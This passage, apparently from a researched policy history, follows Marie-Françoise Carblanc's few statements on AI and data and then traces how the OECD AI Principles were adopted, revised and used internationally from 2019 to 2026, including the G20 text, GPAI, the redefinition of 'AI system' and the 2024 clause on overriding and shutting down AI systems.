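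Anders Hektor, a Swedish official, had said that the Cancún declaration was surprisingly easy to agree on. Near the end of the session, Nelson replied that this was because nearly every government and most companies had deliberately avoided anything controversial. He said ministers had not discussed what happens when a Brazilian company stores its data in the United States or Ireland, how much online surveillance is acceptable, or how copyright should change. He especially wanted them to settle when the police may see data from connected devices in people's homes. Carblanc thanked him and others for their more critical comments and closed the session, which had run out of time. Nelson's point is the most serious objection to the OECD's way of working, because the more groups a text has to satisfy, the stronger the temptation to leave out whatever divides them.

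### Three challenges from AI

Only one known remark by Carblanc is specifically about AI. On 6 June 2017 the OECD held a three-hour discussion called "Me, Myself & A.I." at its annual public forum in Paris. The OECD's programme (2017) lists her first among five opening speakers, ahead of a McKinsey partner, the founder of an AI company, Italy's digital commissioner and a Danish minister. An attendee's unsigned and undated notes, *Me, Myself and A.I*, list the same five people in the same order. The single line under Carblanc's name gives employment, legal liability and bias as three challenges with AI.

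This is second-hand evidence, and there is no known recording to check it against. The attendee probably got the topics right, since a list of three is easy to write down. But the notes contain none of her reasons or proposed remedies, and she may have been summarising the OECD's work rather than giving her own priorities.

Her choice of topics was not unusual. Employment had been on the Cancún agenda, and after the OECD's AI conference that October, TUAC (2017) observed that unions were clearly not alone in worrying about AI's effects on jobs and society. According to Weisler, liability had come up at an OECD seminar on self-driving cars the day before the João Pessoa session. The AI Principles deal with bias and employment but not with legal liability, and it is not known whether Carblanc wanted it included.

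A second appearance on AI seems never to have taken place. The Internet Governance Forum's *Developing principles for AI in society* (2018) is a proposal for a workshop at that year's forum, with Carblanc as a confirmed speaker on the OECD's search for principles. Two of her staff, Karine Perset and Nobuhisa Nishigata, were among the organisers. The forum's advisory group did not choose the proposal. Workshop 396 is missing from both the approved and the merged sessions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 Workshop Selection Results* (2018), and from the programme in its *IGF 2018 Workshops* (2018). The proposal does show that Carblanc was willing to speak about the principles in public while the OECD was preparing them.

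### Data, trust and control

Her most recent known statement is on the website of the Datasphere Initiative, where she is a trustee. It is undated, but the page has a 2024 copyright notice and describes her as a former OECD head of division. She calls data an economic, social and political asset and argues that it can flow with trust, "for the benefit of all and not just select entities", only under reliable governance. Without it, in her view, data moves anarchically and without control.

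These are her best-attested words on the subject because they are in writing and under her name, though a short statement on an organisation's website is partly promotional. She made the same link between trust and the movement of data in 2016. Her concern about who benefits is more explicit here than in the captions, and Byhovskaya would presumably have welcomed it. But Carblanc does not identify the "select entities" or say what reliable governance consists of, so a platform company and a trade union could both sign the statement.

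### What she is not known to have addressed

None of these statements deals with catastrophic risks from AI or with people losing control of AI systems. The "control" in the Datasphere statement is control over data. She is also not on record about whether rules for AI should be legally binding. This gap is perhaps more surprising, because she is a former judge and spent years working on voluntary rules.

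Masahiko Tominaga, the Japanese vice-minister, included loss of control among the risks of AI at the Geneva panel of December 2017, as Saez reported. The OECD had organised that panel with his ministry, and the chair of the committee that Carblanc's division served moderated it. She almost certainly knew of the subject, but her silence on it doesn't show what she thought. Her one recorded remark on AI, made more than five years before the release of ChatGPT, is a line in someone else's notes. She may well have said more in talks or interviews that are hard to trace, particularly in French.

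## International use of the Principles since May 2019

Carblanc left the Digital Economy Policy Division within months of the adoption of the AI Principles, so most of what followed happened under her successor, Audrey Plonk. The OECD identified Carblanc as head in June 2019. Plonk had the post by 15 November, when she was due to moderate a closing session in London, according to the agenda in the OECD's *Encouraging Digital Security Innovation* (2019). Fromow Rangel (2019), a Mexican regulator and vice-chair of CDEP, attached to his travel report an agenda in which the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation was to introduce Plonk to the committee as the "newly appointed" head on 21 November.

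Carblanc probably left between July and mid-November. CDEP met in July, and an introduction in November suggests that delegates had not yet worked with Plonk as head. The Datasphere Initiative (2022) called Carblanc a former head when it announced its trustees, but did not say when she left. Plonk came from Intel, where she had worked on security policy.

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of national AI policies and data, was developed partly under Carblanc and partly under Plonk. OECD staff were planning it by October 2018. In November 2019 they demonstrated it live to CDEP, and Karine Perset told a meeting in Berlin that some 47 countries had already supplied more than 270 policies and other initiatives. Staff could hardly have gathered all that in a few weeks, so much of the work must date from Carblanc's time, although no known source records her decisions about it.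 The Observatory launched in February 2020, under Plonk.

### The G20 AI Principles

The G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, took up the OECD text in June 2019, when Japan held the presidency. Its ministers reproduced the five principles for AI systems and the five recommendations to governments, but they "supported" the principles and only "took note" of the recommendations. They left out the OECD's definitions and its arrangements for monitoring.

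At the Berlin meeting, Perset called the two sets of principles similar. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 talks, corrected her, saying they were identical, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is less clear how firmly the G20's leaders committed themselves. The OECD (2024) told its Council that they had "endorsed" the G20 principles, but used the weaker word "welcomed" in its notes to the Recommendation.

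Six governments that had not signed the Recommendation accepted the G20 text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. This did not make them adherents, so they did not have to account to the OECD for what they did afterwards. Their acceptance still has some value, because a critic of Chinese policy can now quote words that China has approved.

At the same session in Berlin, Robert Strayer, an American official, praised the OECD principles as an expression of values that democracies share. He contrasted them with China's use of facial recognition to pick out members of a minority, and said that more than a million people were in camps there without due process. China had accepted the same principles, including respect for human rights, five months earlier. Either China did not think the principles applied to its policing, or it did not expect anyone to hold it to them.

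### What the Observatory collects

Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact in each participating government to report new AI policies through a structured survey that includes fields for the budget and the people a policy is meant to reach. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them.

The Observatory also publishes data on research, investment, jobs and skills, some of which comes from companies. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, who had served on AIGO, told the Berlin meeting that her company was supplying records of scientific publications and data on skills from LinkedIn, which it owns. Governments would struggle to collect such data themselves, but the arrangement means they partly rely on a large AI developer for information about the industry.

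Two later additions are more practical. One is a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy, which listed more than 700 by early 2024. The other is a monitor that tracks AI incidents through press reports, because companies do not disclose many of them. A wrongly refused loan is unlikely to make the news, so the monitor will miss much of the everyday harm that the AI Principles are about.

An informal network of experts advises on this work. According to the OECD, governments, the European Commission and the four stakeholder groups nominate members, and OECD staff add others. The network had over 400 members in early 2024, compared with 55 participants in the original AIGO. Its members worked in six groups, on risk and accountability, incidents, computing power and climate, the future of AI, an AI index, and privacy. The experts report to a working party of national officials, which has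 directed the OECD's AI work since 2022.

The OECD set up the privacy group only in early 2024. The group was meant to bring together specialists in AI and data protection and to look for links between the two sets of principles. In 2019, governments had left unresolved a conflict between those principles over large datasets.

### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada wanted something closer to a scientific body, and in December 2018 they announced an International Panel on AI. President Emmanuel Macron had compared the idea to the UN's panel on climate change. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which the two countries presented to CDEP in November 2019. The agenda listed the item for "information and comment", so delegates had no decision to make.

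GPAI began in June 2020 and ran research and pilot projects, while the OECD compared policies and set standards. From the start, the OECD housed GPAI's secretariat, and GPAI took its values from the AI Principles. Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud, who joined the OECD that August to run the secretariat, had previously led digital policy at the International Chamber of Commerce, according to the OECD.

This left many of the same governments paying for two bodies with separate experts on overlapping subjects. In July 2024 they agreed to combine them under the GPAI name, with OECD countries and GPAI's other members taking part on equal terms. The merger reduced duplication and gave countries outside the OECD, such as India, a regular place in its AI work. By April 2025 a single division oversaw GPAI, the Observatory and a joint expert network. Its acting head was Perset, Carblanc's former subordinate,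 according to SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), a contributor's page from a Singapore AI conference.

Macron had described a panel to assess the science, and GPAI never quite became one. The "State of the Science" report that Britain commissioned at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 came closer to what he had described.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Governments changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023. The 2019 version referred to objectives that people define, but a system may also learn objectives nobody wrote down from its training data. The new version covers both kinds. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that it includes chatbots and image generators, and accounts for systems that keep changing after release.

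European lawmakers were finishing the EU's AI Act at the time and adopted nearly the same words.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How outputs arise | Not stated | The system infers from its input how to generate them | The same |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds content | The same as the OECD since 2023 |
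| What they influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | The system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The wording matters more in the Act because it determines who has legal duties. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If a bank's staff decide how many points each answer on a loan form is worth, and a computer adds them up, the system probably falls outside the Act. The Act does cover a model that learns from past repayments, and it classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The OECD's Recommendation has no such exclusion, so two regulators using almost the same definition could disagree about whether the bank's points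 system counts as AI.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI also uses the 2023 definition, and the US Congress had put the 2019 version into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The OECD also lists the United Nations as a user, but its list covers guidance as well as law. In turn, the OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match the wording of other international processes.

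In May 2024 ministers revised the principles themselves. The main changes were:

- people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways;
- AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression;
- safeguards should cover misuse, whether deliberate or not, and uses that the developer did not intend;
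- companies should work with their suppliers and users to manage risks, including risks to labour rights and intellectual property;
- governments should make their rules for AI work together across borders.

Ministers also moved record-keeping and risk management into the accountability principle. This makes accountability more concrete than in 2019, because a company now answers for having a process as well as for the result. The applicant refused by the bank gains a little, since the explanation should now cover where the data came from, but only "where feasible and useful".

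The clause on overriding systems is the closest the OECD has come to addressing the worry about losing control of AI, which Japan's vice-minister had raised in 2017. The clause applies "as appropriate", and ministers did not say how a developer should show that a shutdown would work. Privacy moved into the title of the second principle, but the Principles still have no separate counterpart to the three limits on collecting and using data.

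### Whether voluntary principles change anything

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher, made the general case against relying on such texts in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share a duty to their patients, have long experience of applying principles and can lose their licence, whereas AI developers have little of this. An earlier experiment gives his doubts some support. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas, and found that telling participants to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. But governments may respond differently from programmers because they have to report to other governments.

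The OECD's 2024 report to its Council is much more positive. It concludes that adherents are carrying out the Recommendation, that 41 of them have a national AI strategy, and that the AI Principles are a "significant and useful international reference". Among the governments it names, Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the AI Principles in their strategies, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidance for public bodies.

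Some of this is open to doubt because the OECD was assessing its own standard, mostly from what governments reported about themselves. It also sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023, and few seem to have replied. The report describes what "most Adherents" saw as the main risks of advanced AI, but its chart of those risks is based on seven replies, when there were 46 adherents. The chart of opportunities is based on seventeen.

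The less flattering findings are more believable, because the OECD had no reason to exaggerate them. Some governments said their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures. Several thought the AI Principles were not enough to deal with the risks and that regulation was also needed. Few countries had any system for evaluating their AI strategies.

Even accurate reports of this kind would not show that the AI Principles caused the policies. The OECD compared national strategies with the Principles and found that most had themes in common, such as inclusive growth, research and skills. But these themes are so broad that almost any AI strategy would include them, and Canada, Japan and France had published strategies before the Principles existed.

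A government that cites the Principles may be citing ideas it contributed. The OECD says that Japan refers to them in major policies. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, told the Berlin meeting that Japan had put forward eight draft principles in 2016, among them transparency, security, safety, privacy and accountability. Japan also supported the OECD's work on AI and sent experts to AIGO. The Principles probably reflect Japanese policy at least as much as they shaped it.

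The American example is weaker still. The OECD cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which promised workers a say "including through collective bargaining", as evidence that governments were helping workers through the transition to AI. Governments had left collective bargaining out of the AI Principles, so that promise must have come from elsewhere. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the United States remained an adherent in good standing.

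The definition is the best evidence of influence. The wording is distinctive, the dates fit, and EU lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble that their definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The OECD affected which systems the law covers, but it did not cause the EU to regulate AI, since the Commission had already proposed the Act in 2021. Companies also benefit because they can use one definition in several markets.

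Researchers would need a different kind of study to find out whether the principles on fairness or transparency had a similar effect. They could compare drafts of a national policy from before and after a government consulted the OECD, or follow similar countries, only some of which adhered to the Principles. The OECD published its first progress report in 2021 and another in 2023, but both described what governments were doing without making such comparisons.

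### From principles to practical tools, 2024 to 2026

Much of the OECD's recent work responds to governments' requests for more practical help. Its AI Policy Toolkit is meant to help officials turn the AI Principles into policies that suit their own country. The toolkit should be most useful to governments with few AI specialists, which had named a lack of knowledge and money among their obstacles.

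The OECD's due diligence guidance is for companies. It extends to AI a method that the OECD already recommends to business in general. A company looks for harm that it or its suppliers might cause, acts to prevent it, checks the results, reports on them and helps to put right any damage. Before buying the scoring model, the bank would therefore ask how the developer had tested it. The guidance is voluntary, but it gives an outsider more specific questions to ask than the accountability principle does.

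The AI Index is an attempt to measure countries' progress on trustworthy AI. An expert group began designing it in September 2023 with Oxford's Saïd Business School. An index could put pressure on governments that adopt a strategy and then do little. It could also reward the wrong things, because it is easier to count strategies and research spending than to find out whether people can successfully challenge a decision.

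The OECD has also taken on monitoring a text that it did not adopt. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and later asked the OECD to find ways of tracking whether they follow it. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial of the resulting reporting framework. Companies report on themselves, much as governments do for the Observatory, so the framework has a similar weakness. But it collects information about developers' practices directly from the developers, which the Observatory's survey of governments cannot do.

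On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control, with provisions on disclosing risks and incidents and on independent checks. The compact could take some of its wording from the OECD's clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems. However, the text that Japan brought to the G20 in 2019 was already finished and had no provisions for members to report or be inspected. China and Russia, and probably the United States, would find independent checks much harder to accept.
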